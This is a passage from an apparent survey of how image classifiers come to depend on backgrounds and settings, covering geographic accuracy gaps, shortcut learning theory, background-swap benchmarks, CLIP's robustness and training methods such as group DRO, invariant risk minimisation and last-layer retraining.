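Two later papers questioned how much of the drop in accuracy came from the controlled changes. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that the models received whole scenes, often containing several objects, instead of the region around the object they had to name. A model that labels the table under a teapot is marked wrong, but it has not failed to recognise a teapot. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that ImageNet's training pictures are less cluttered, though it still recommends ObjectNet as a test. The random assignment also changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the overall drop does not measure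 how much each contributed.

Much of that gap later closed. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and 76.2% on ImageNet, according to figures collected in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023). The two tests have different categories, so the four-point difference does not exactly measure how much the unusual positions lower accuracy.

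### Soap in Nepal and stoves in East Asia

In 2017, Shankar and colleagues reported signs that a classifier's confidence in some categories depended on where in the world the picture was taken. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, measured how location affected accuracy. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things in 264 homes across 54 countries, which also records each household's income. They tested five commercial services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and one network trained on public data. A system got credit if human annotators judged that any of its first five answers matched the label.

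Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The systems mostly labelled a piece of soap from a home in Nepal as food, such as cheese, bread or a burger, but more readily recognised a pump bottle of soap in Britain. Objects also appeared in different settings. For example, people without a bathroom keep their toothbrushes elsewhere.

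DeVries and colleagues traced the problem partly to how people collect training pictures. Well-known datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers mostly searched the web in English. Searching for the same thing, such as a wedding, in Hindi returned visibly different pictures. Some of the errors probably come from the labels. In poorer homes, the Dollar Street label "refrigerator" can refer to pots and pans used for cooling.

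Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, tried to find out how the pictures differed. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 pictures with three typical pictures of the same category and marked how it differed from them. They marked texture five times as often for low-income homes as for high-income ones (10.2% against 2.0%), but they marked most other factors, including background, about equally often for both groups.

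CLIP's accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Texture, darker lighting and objects blocking the view were the factors most strongly associated with the extra errors. Picture resolution explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

This points to the objects more than the rooms, but not decisively. A mark for "background" shows only that the background differs from those in the typical pictures, not by how much, so a dirt floor and an unusual carpet count the same. The typical pictures were also the ones a network had classified most confidently, so it is less surprising that networks struggled with pictures unlike them.

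Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned new photographs for *GeoDE* to get comparable pictures from different regions. More than 4,500 people in six regions took 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, at $1.08 each. The object had to be well lit, sharp and unobstructed, and to fill at least a quarter of the picture. These rules remove much of the difference in lighting and framing that remains in Dollar Street.

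CLIP correctly identified the object in 85.8% of the pictures from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region differed from the average by more than chance would explain. Accuracy for stoves was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, and accuracy for fences was over 88% in Europe and 60% in Africa.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 38,353 ImageNet pictures, then replaced about three quarters of them with GeoDE pictures and trained it again. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 87.8% on GeoDE's own test pictures and from 60% to 69% on Dollar Street. The nine-point gain on Dollar Street is the better measure of the effect of geographical variety, because some of the 21-point gain on GeoDE must come from learning that collection's style. The style is distinctive enough for a classifier to tell GeoDE from Dollar Street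 96.1% of the time, though the two collections also contain different objects.

Better models had not closed the regional gap by 2023. Richards and colleagues compared 98 models and found that the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, an older type of network, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. The Dollar Street gap more than tripled from the weakest model to the strongest. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since a model that recognises little anywhere cannot have a large gap. But as models improved, accuracy rose almost twice as fast on images from Europe as on images from Africa. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer on more representative images cut the gap by more than two thirds.

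### Three causes of a drop

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, gave names to the causes that these tests had mixed. If a picture consists of a background b and an object f, and the two are independent once the category y is known, then

$$P(b,f,y)=P(b\mid y)\,P(f\mid y)\,P(y)$$

A change in the first term is context shift, as when a coyote appears in front of a different camera. A change in the second is design shift, as when a stove has one burner instead of four. A change in the third is prior shift, when some categories become more or less common. The independence assumption is a simplification, because the same light falls on the object and the background, as it did on the leaves and paper in PlantVillage.

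One study tried to measure the prior shift using Flickr pictures whose coordinates placed them in the United States or Asia. The researchers trained a network on the American pictures and tested it on both sets, then repeated the experiment with roughly equal numbers of pictures in each category.

| Task | Accuracy in the US | Accuracy in Asia | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, original mix | 56.35% | 36.27% | 20.1 |
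| Scenes, balanced | 55.52% | 42.60% | 12.9 |
| Objects, original mix | 56.35% | 36.98% | 19.4 |
| Objects, balanced | 52.72% | 37.30% | 15.4 |

The mix of categories seems to explain about seven points of the drop for scenes and four for objects. But for objects, balancing hardly raised accuracy in Asia, and the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy in the United States fell. Balancing also removed about a quarter of the categories, which makes the task easier, and left fewer pictures for training. Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of the mix more convincingly, because they kept the overall pneumonia rate and the number of patients fixed.

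The drop in accuracy for objects is larger when networks are compared on the same test pictures. A network trained on Asian pictures scored 60.37% on the Asian object pictures, 23 percentage points more than the network trained on American pictures, although it had less than half as many training pictures.

Kalluri and colleagues did not separate context from design in the same way, but their results by category give some clues. Accuracy fell considerably on animals, although a species looks much the same on both continents, which suggests habitat and weather as causes. It also fell on candles, brooms and sewing machines, whose designs vary. It fell least on food, such as ice cream and bottled water.

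Heat maps of individual errors also suggest both causes. The American network labelled one Asian kitchen an art studio, apparently because of its surroundings. In another picture, it located an oil lamp correctly but labelled it a bouquet. Training pictures with more varied backgrounds might have prevented the first error, but preventing the second would have required pictures of similar lamps.

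## What networks take from the background (2018 onwards)

A drop in accuracy in a new place shows that something a network learned does not work there, but not how the network came to use the setting. In the cow and camel example, the best possible classifier relied on the background because it predicted the category better than the animal did. Real networks can favour the background even when the object predicts the category just as well, because of how they learn cues during training.

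### How an easy cue crowds out a harder one

Training adjusts a network's coefficients to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right category a low probability. With two categories, let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let f be the network's score, which is positive when it favours "cow". The usual loss for one picture, and the probability p that the network gives to the right answer, are

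$$\ell=\ln\bigl(1+e^{-yf}\bigr), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-yf}}$$

Each picture changes the coefficients in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.01 once p reaches 99%, regardless of which cue raised p.

Suppose background and shape both indicate the right animal every time, but the background is three times as strong, meaning that the same change in its weight moves the score three times as far. Grass that fills most of a picture might be a strong cue in this sense, and the outline of a distant cow a weak one. If both weights start at zero, they grow at the rates

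$$\frac{dw_{\mathrm{background}}}{dt}=3(1-p), \qquad \frac{dw_{\mathrm{shape}}}{dt}=1-p$$

The background's weight grows three times as fast as the shape's, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the score, so the background always contributes nine tenths of the total. The table compares this with training on shape alone, with time in arbitrary units.

| Training time | Probability given to the right answer, using both cues | Shape's part of the score, using both cues | Score when trained on shape alone |
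|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 4.57 |

At time 10, a network trained on shape alone would give the right answer a probability of 90%. A network trained on both shape and background would give it only 61% using its shape weight alone, and it classifies a cow on sand as a camel with 97% confidence. Training ten times longer barely helps, because the background has already made the loss so small that little gradient remains to improve the shape weight.

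*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for networks simple enough to behave like a linear function of their coefficients. When two cues occur together in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. In the example above, doubling the strength of the background would cut shape's contribution to the score at time 10 from 0.46 to 0.16. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which dealt with frequency instead of strength. A feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of one present in only some, so a sheet of paper under every leaf can slow the learning of a lesion that shows on only some of them.

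In another experiment from the 2020 work, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points on a plane when no straight line could separate them. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of restraining the coefficients made no difference. A penalty on large scores made the network use vertical position again. This supports the explanation, since the penalty counters the high confidence that keeps the network from learning the second feature.

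Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant cue holds in the test pictures too, leaving the weaker cues unlearned can keep a network from fitting noise. Starvation may therefore even raise the score on a random split of pictures from a single source.

### Networks that ignore half the picture

In the logistic example, shape still accounts for a tenth of the score. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found networks in which the harder cue contributed nothing. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue allows, with one piece being the simplest.

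In their most picture-like test, the researchers joined two small images, one above the other. One class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four well-known networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the vehicles at random, the networks' scores hardly changed, but when they replaced the digits, the scores were unrelated to the label. One of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were also learnable.

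A second test used lists of numbers instead of pictures. The simple cue was right 95% of the time, while each complex cue was always right. Networks trained on all the cues relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new examples, whereas networks trained without the simple cue scored 100%. So a preference for simple cues can lower accuracy even on data from the familiar source, where shortcuts are usually thought to help.

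It is less clear how far this extends to photographs. Images of a 0 and a 1 are among the easiest to tell apart, and few backgrounds differ as clearly. Shah and colleagues hypothesized that misleading cues tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the evidence for simplicity bias came from partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied a definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than those that classify photographs.

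Removing an obvious shortcut may not remove the harm. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model's bias toward simple examples can make it perform worse on one group, even when the data is balanced, if that group's pictures are more complex for the model.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on texture or shape to recognize objects. They used a program that transfers the style of one picture to another to make pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a common network trained on ImageNet, classified this cat as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, and its next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan. People shown such pictures mostly identified the objects by shape.

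The same type of network learned to use shape when it was trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so its design did not force it to rely on texture. Ordinary ImageNet pictures evidently let a network do well without using outlines much.

Texture bias differs from background bias because a texture can belong to the animal itself, as an elephant's skin does. But grass, bark and rippled water are textures too. A network that identifies patches of texture depends less on finding the animal's outline, which probably makes it easier for the background to influence its prediction.

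### Swapping the backgrounds in ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough early measurements of the background's effect. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and built seven altered versions of the test pictures. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures from these categories. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

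| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From another picture of the same category | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a picture of a random category | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | Always from the next category in the list | 71.2% |
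| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of the background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Covered with a black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |

Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would exaggerate the background's influence, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges. Mixed-Same images also have those edges, but their backgrounds still suit the category. The 14.3-point difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is therefore the better estimate of how much accuracy the network loses when the background no longer matches the category. A black background reduced accuracy less than a random one, so much of the loss comes from backgrounds that suggest a wrong category.

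With the object removed, the network was still right three to five times as often as by guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from traces of the object. In No-FG, the blacked-out area keeps the object's outline, which probably explains why accuracy is 22 points higher than with a black rectangle. Even a rectangle reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black, which had no backgrounds to learn from, scored about 23% on the two versions with covered objects.

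Xiao and colleagues also report that a network "requires" the background for about 35% of pictures, meaning that it classifies the originals correctly but fails when the background is random. That figure overstates the network's reliance on backgrounds. The network was trained on about a quarter as many pictures, and pasting cut-out objects onto suitable backgrounds was enough to lower its accuracy from 86.0 to 73.8%, so some of the 35% must be failures on badly cut-out objects.

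They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's category instead. This is a worst-case figure, obtained by searching through many backgrounds. A few backgrounds were unusually effective, including an insect background that made the network label up to 52% of the other objects "insect". This kind of mistake is uncommon in unaltered pictures. Only 3% were cases where the original background misled the network but it got the object right on a random background.

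These results fit the starvation account better than the extreme form of simplicity bias. The network used both object and background, and it still classified three quarters of the pictures correctly when the background was random. None of the networks ignored the objects the way other networks ignored the vehicles under the digits.

Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories depended less on the background. For ResNet-50, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 6.0 points instead of 14.3. Splitting the researchers' nine categories into 144 finer ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, though one might expect finer categories to matter more, since telling 116 breeds of dog apart requires information about the dog itself. Using more pictures of the same categories hardly changed the gap, and the researchers did not explain the difference. More accurate networks were better at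 classifying images from the background alone, and also did better when the background did not match the object.

Training on Mixed-Rand pictures, where the background carries no information about the object's category, raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 53.6% to 71.5% and cut accuracy on backgrounds alone to about 15%. It also lowered accuracy on the original pictures from 86.0% to 73.2%. Part of that drop comes from training on pasted pictures, and part from losing a cue that helps on ImageNet.

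*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the semantic distance between object and background grows. Its controls are objects on black, white and noise backgrounds.

### Encoding the setting and relying on it

A network that can tell grass from sand has not necessarily used the difference to answer "cow". The last layer of a classifier computes the score of each category k from the features φ of the picture x:

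$$s_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\varphi_j(x)$$

A network's features encode the setting if the setting can be predicted from their values. The final layer relies on the setting if its weights make the difference between the class scores change when the setting changes. Even if a feature for grass encodes the setting perfectly, it doesn't affect the choice between "cow" and "camel" when it has the same weight for both.

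Waterbirds is a widely used artificial dataset for testing how much models rely on the background. It consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land, and in the usual training set 95% of the birds are on the matching background. Researchers score models by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the model does worst.

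Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained only a final layer on CLIP's features, and worst-group accuracy was 61.6%. It was 91.3% when they kept the same features but fitted the final layer by last-layer retraining, which uses a sample with balanced backgrounds. The features already contained nearly everything needed to recognise the birds, but the first final layer put too much weight on the background.

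When every training bird was on its matching background, the ordinary final layer scored 24.5% on the worst group, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer whose pictures of each category come from one place is in the same situation. The features may still describe the bird, but nothing in the training set makes the final layer rely on the bird rather than the background.

### Neurons that respond to patches of farm images

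Researchers have also looked for signs of the background in layers before the last. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (November 2026) examined networks trained on five collections of crop, weed and flower photographs in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. They cut small patches from the corners and centre of each picture, most of which show little of the plant being classified, and recorded how strongly individual neurons responded to them. A neuron here is one of the quantities a layer computes, averaged over the patch.

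For each neuron, the researchers collected patches that activated it strongly and patches that activated it weakly. They described every patch with standard measurements of edges, texture and other properties. A program then searched for a rule that separated the two groups, such as a texture measurement falling within a certain range. They derived the rules from 70% of the patches and tested them on the rest.

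A rule passed if patches that fit it activated the neuron significantly more than patches that did not, and if the difference was at least medium in size. A medium difference means roughly that, when one patch of each kind is compared, the patch that fits the rule activates the neuron more about two times in three. Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 48,013 reached this test, and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. If the rules had been worthless, no more than about 5% should have passed.

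The share fell with depth, from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in deeper layers and 12.0% in the deepest. Part of the fall could come from the choice of measurements. The researchers asked a language model which families of measurements to try at each depth, and the two most successful families, which both describe edges or oriented texture, were tried only in the middle layers. But the figure for one family of texture measurements tried at all three depths also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%. Deep features probably combine properties in ways that such measurements cannot describe.

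The 27.4% figure is limited evidence of bias. A network whose answers did not depend on the background would still need neurons that respond to edges and texture to recognize the plant. The study does not compare its networks with networks trained on images with uninformative backgrounds. The share of validated rules also did not track the degree of bias. It was lowest for cassava (19.2%), where the networks did far better than chance on patches alone, and highest for sugarcane (40.5%), where they did only moderately better.

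Dalal and colleagues accept that these associations do not show which features influence a decision. They found encoding. To show reliance, they would have to change the features and see whether the answer changes.

### Cues that spread inside the network

Wang and Lu made that kind of intervention in *Inference Dynamics* (also November 2026), using Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and an extra object beside the car can indicate the type of car. For each picture, they made a second version without the cue and ran both through the same network. At a chosen layer, they replaced the original picture's values at the cue's location with those from the second version, then ran the remaining layers.

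They measured the share of the cue's effect that this replacement removed. If z is the original score of the predicted category, z₀ its score for the picture without the cue and z_l its score after replacement at layer l, then

$$W_l=\frac{z-z_l}{z-z_0}$$

W is 1 when the replacement works as well as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 when it does nothing. In the early layers, the replacement mostly worked. Further on, the difference between the two runs spread beyond the cue's location, and later still W dropped and stayed low. This last stage, called evidence lock-in, occurred in 86 to 93% of cases, typically about 60% of the way through the network.

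The cue's effect persists only when the cue is deleted halfway through the network, from the positions where it entered. Deleting it from the picture removes the effect by definition, since that is how the effect was measured. The paper's subtitle, which describes classifiers that keep using cues after removal, therefore suggests something stranger than what happened. Any network must carry information from the parts of a picture to a single answer, so lock-in has to happen somewhere, and the useful finding is that it happens well before the end of the network.

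Some heat maps show which locations in a late layer mattered most, but the values at the bird's location in that layer may already contain information about the water around it. A map that highlights the bird is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored the background.

Wang and Lu trained a small add-on to fill in the cue's location as if the cue were absent. Using it before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than using it afterwards. Deleting the cue from the Waterbirds pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% on pictures where bird and background matched.

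The method needs a mask marking where the cue is, so it would not find an unknown shortcut. It also does not suit capture bias, since a colour cast or a camera's sharpening affects the object as well as the background. The researchers kept only the pictures in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score, so their percentages do not show how often networks use the background.

### What captions change

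All the networks in the ImageNet-9 tests had been trained on images labelled by category. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on captioned images from across the web. Training on so many sources might keep a model from associating objects with particular settings.

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training moves the list for a picture closer to the list for its own caption and further from those for other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and the model compares them. With u for the picture's list, t for a phrase's list and τ for a constant that sets how sharply the model chooses, the score of category k is

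$$s_k=\frac{u\cdot t_k}{\tau}$$

The model turns these scores into probabilities with the same formula the plant disease app uses. This requires no further training, so researchers call it zero-shot classification.

CLIP did far better than earlier networks on tests that differ from ImageNet, including ObjectNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the possible causes one at a time and ruled out the number of pictures, the use of language and the loss function as main causes. Switching the training pictures from ImageNet to the Flickr collection YFCC made a substantial difference. Captions seem to have helped mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection.

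CLIP's robustness may also come from web training pictures that are very similar to the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training pictures that resembled the test sets more than ImageNet's own pictures do. Models trained on the remaining pictures performed almost as well, and still far better than comparable ImageNet models. This is good evidence against the similarity explanation, but it doesn't show which kind of variety in the training data matters. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question and noted that some of the key experiments used models with low accuracy.

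Drawing images from many sources should help most against capture bias, because photographers use different cameras, lighting and viewpoints. But nearly all of them photograph polar bears on snow and ice, where polar bears live, so adding more photographers leaves that correlation in place. In the terms of Ye and colleagues, a varied collection reduces diversity shift but can leave correlation shift as large as before. Web collections also remain different enough for a network to distinguish between them.

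CLIP's training task rewards encoding the setting as well as the object, since a caption may mention the ice along with the bear. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto random scenes 300,000 times and compared the features of each combined picture with the sum of the features of the object and the scene. The similarity, where 1 is the maximum, was about 0.8 for CLIP and 0.9 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. It was 0.63 to 0.75 for networks trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. They conclude that the background stays strongly encoded, as a nearly separate component. The effect is probably a little weaker than these figures suggest, because CLIP-style features for any two natural pictures tend to point in similar directions.

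### Polar bears on grass

CounterAnimal, a 2024 collection of natural photographs, tests how much models like CLIP rely on the background. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal with ImageNet labels, each photographed in both common and uncommon surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass for the latter. CLIP models did fairly well on the common pictures and significantly worse on the uncommon ones, a drop that its creators attribute partly to reliance on the background.

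*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone cannot account for the accuracy gaps on CounterAnimal in the models it examined. In natural photographs, the animal changes along with its surroundings. A polar bear on grass may be in a zoo, with a dirty coat, behind a fence or further from the camera. CounterAnimal's photographs avoid the rough edges of cut-and-paste pictures, but they lack the main advantage of those pictures, which is that the object stays the same when the background changes.

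*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) returns to holding the object fixed, but uses generated scenes instead of pasted ones. It puts each of 33 ImageNet categories, from black swans to dishwashers, into the same set of surroundings, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes, so no category has a background of its own.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Zaazou and Thomas tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds without training either model on it. CLIP had an average accuracy of 74.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. SigLIP 2, the more recent model, did no better, at 72.4% and 50.9%. Any reliance they had on water and land backgrounds therefore came from their web training data.

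Part of the weakness may come from the class names. A model that prefers "landbird" to "waterbird" for most pictures will do badly on some group of water birds whatever the background. The same caution applies to SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy of 36.3% on natural pictures from CounterAnimal, where it had to distinguish two songbirds, the brambling and the bulbul.

Newer models that answer questions about pictures in sentences can report things that are not there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three of them, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It sorted pictures into four groups by whether an object was present and whether its usual surroundings were present, then asked each model whether the picture contained the object.

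| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.8% | 47.5% |

A separate test used pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The untreated model reported the missing object in 61.2% of pictures where it had been masked out, and in 64.8% of those where a program had filled the gap. The mask's outline could have revealed the object, as in ImageNet-9, but the model also reported the object in 56.0% of photographs that had never contained it.

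A tendency to answer "yes" to everything does not explain this. The three models were also tested on a version of POPE that asks about absent objects chosen at random. Their published accuracy and recall imply that they wrongly answered "yes" for only 19 to 23% of these objects. Suggestive surroundings therefore seem to make the error almost three times as common, although the two tests use different pictures and the researchers selected those in the first test to provoke the error. All three models are small by the standards of 2026, and the largest commercial models may be less easily misled.

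## Training methods meant to remove the dependence (2019 onwards)

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all training pictures without using information about where each one came from. Most methods for making a model depend less on the setting add that information so that training can compare pictures from different sources.

An early version came from Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, who treated every dataset as a biased sample of the same visual world. They gave each dataset i a linear classifier with weights w_i = w + Δ_i, where all datasets share w and only dataset i uses Δ_i. Training minimises

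$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2+C_1\sum_i L_i(w)+C_2\sum_i L_i(w+\Delta_i)$$

where L_i adds up the errors on dataset i. The term with C₁ makes the shared weights work on every dataset without help, and the term with C₂ lets each Δ_i absorb whatever helps only on its own dataset. A very large λ pushes every Δ_i to zero, which leaves a single classifier for the pooled pictures. On a new dataset, the developer uses w and drops the rest.

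Khosla and colleagues trained on three datasets at a time and tested on a fourth, for five kinds of object. The shared weights beat a classifier trained on the pooled pictures in 24 of 25 comparisons, though that count seems to include the five category averages, and average precision rose by only 2.8%. The dataset-specific weights, Δ_i, had captured real differences between the datasets, because each identified its own dataset's car pictures better than the other three did, although nobody had trained them to do so. But when Tommasi and colleagues separated shared from specific weights using neural network features, simply pooling the datasets worked better.

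### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Most birds in it appear on the matching background, water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land, so a network could get all 56 wrong and lose 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. With n_g pictures in group g and network coefficients θ, the objective is

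$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it takes a picture from one group, raises that group's weight (more for a larger loss), rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the network performs badly therefore come to dominate training. In the cow and camel example, a classifier that follows the background gets every cow on sand wrong, while one that uses only shape gets 90% right in each group, so this objective favours the shape classifier.

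Large networks can fit every training picture. When they do, all the group losses approach zero and the largest is no longer informative. Sagawa and colleagues dealt with this by penalising large coefficients or stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on the Waterbirds test pictures.

| Settings | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group robust, average | Group robust, worst group |
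|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on coefficients | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best after a wider search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Limiting how closely a network can fit its training data hurts the rare group when training minimises the average loss, but helps it when training minimises the worst group's loss, because the network then gives up accuracy elsewhere. Sagawa and colleagues also added a margin, C/√n_g, to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, because networks overfit small groups more. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by three percentage points.

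A much simpler method, drawing training pictures from the four groups equally often, did nearly as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%. Balancing the groups was therefore enough to achieve about 24 of the 28 points that the more complex method gained over ordinary training. Both methods require someone to label the background of every training picture and need at least a few pictures from each group.

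### One final layer for every source

The groups in Waterbirds are combinations of bird and background. Developers often know only which source a picture came from, and minimising the largest loss across sources then helps less. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a solution found this way is also a candidate solution for some weighted average of the sources' losses. In their example, 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. In any weighted mixture of the two, the share is between those figures, so grass remains a good clue.

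Invariant risk minimisation uses the difference between the two countries instead. It looks for features Φ on which one final layer w is the best possible choice in every source e at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{with } w \text{ minimising } R^e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ for every } e$$

Here R^e is the average loss in source e. Each condition contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues fixed w at the number 1 and turned the conditions into a penalty:

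$$\sum_e\Bigl[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

The gradient measures how fast the loss on a source would change if all the network's scores grew slightly. It is zero when the scores are already the right size for that source.

Colored MNIST shows how this approach can expose an unstable cue. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training source, 90% in the second and 10% in the test source. The best score for colour is therefore ln 4, or 1.39, in the first source and ln 9, or 2.20, in the second, so no single score is best for both. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every source, so its best score is always ln 3, or 1.10. But the penalty for relying on colour is small. The best compromise score for colour, 1.73, has a total penalty of 0.015 before multiplying by λ, and its total loss is 0.28 lower than that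 of shape. λ must therefore exceed about 19 before the training objective favours the shape rule over this colour rule.

| Training method | Accuracy on the training sources | Accuracy on the test source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Converting the images to greyscale worked best, but it requires knowing beforehand that colour is the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could detect this from the data.

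Invariant risk minimization has not reliably removed this dependence. Its guarantee covers only linear models and needs more sources as the number of features grows, and its developers could not prove a version for neural networks. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes variants of the coloured-digits test in which colour was the stable cue and shape the unstable one. The penalty used in practice failed most visibly on these variants, so its success on the original test may have depended partly on which cue was stable.

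*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another version of the test, in which each label had two colours and the sources differed in how often each colour appeared. Invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training, while training on grey pictures worked perfectly. The labels seem to have had no colours in common. If so, invariant risk minimisation was bound to fail, because colour predicted the label perfectly in every source and therefore appeared to be a stable cue.

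### Retraining only the last layer

Group robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation both try to change what the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that much of this may be unnecessary. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, then tested them on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on pictures of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background.

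| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds well once the backgrounds were removed. All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features.

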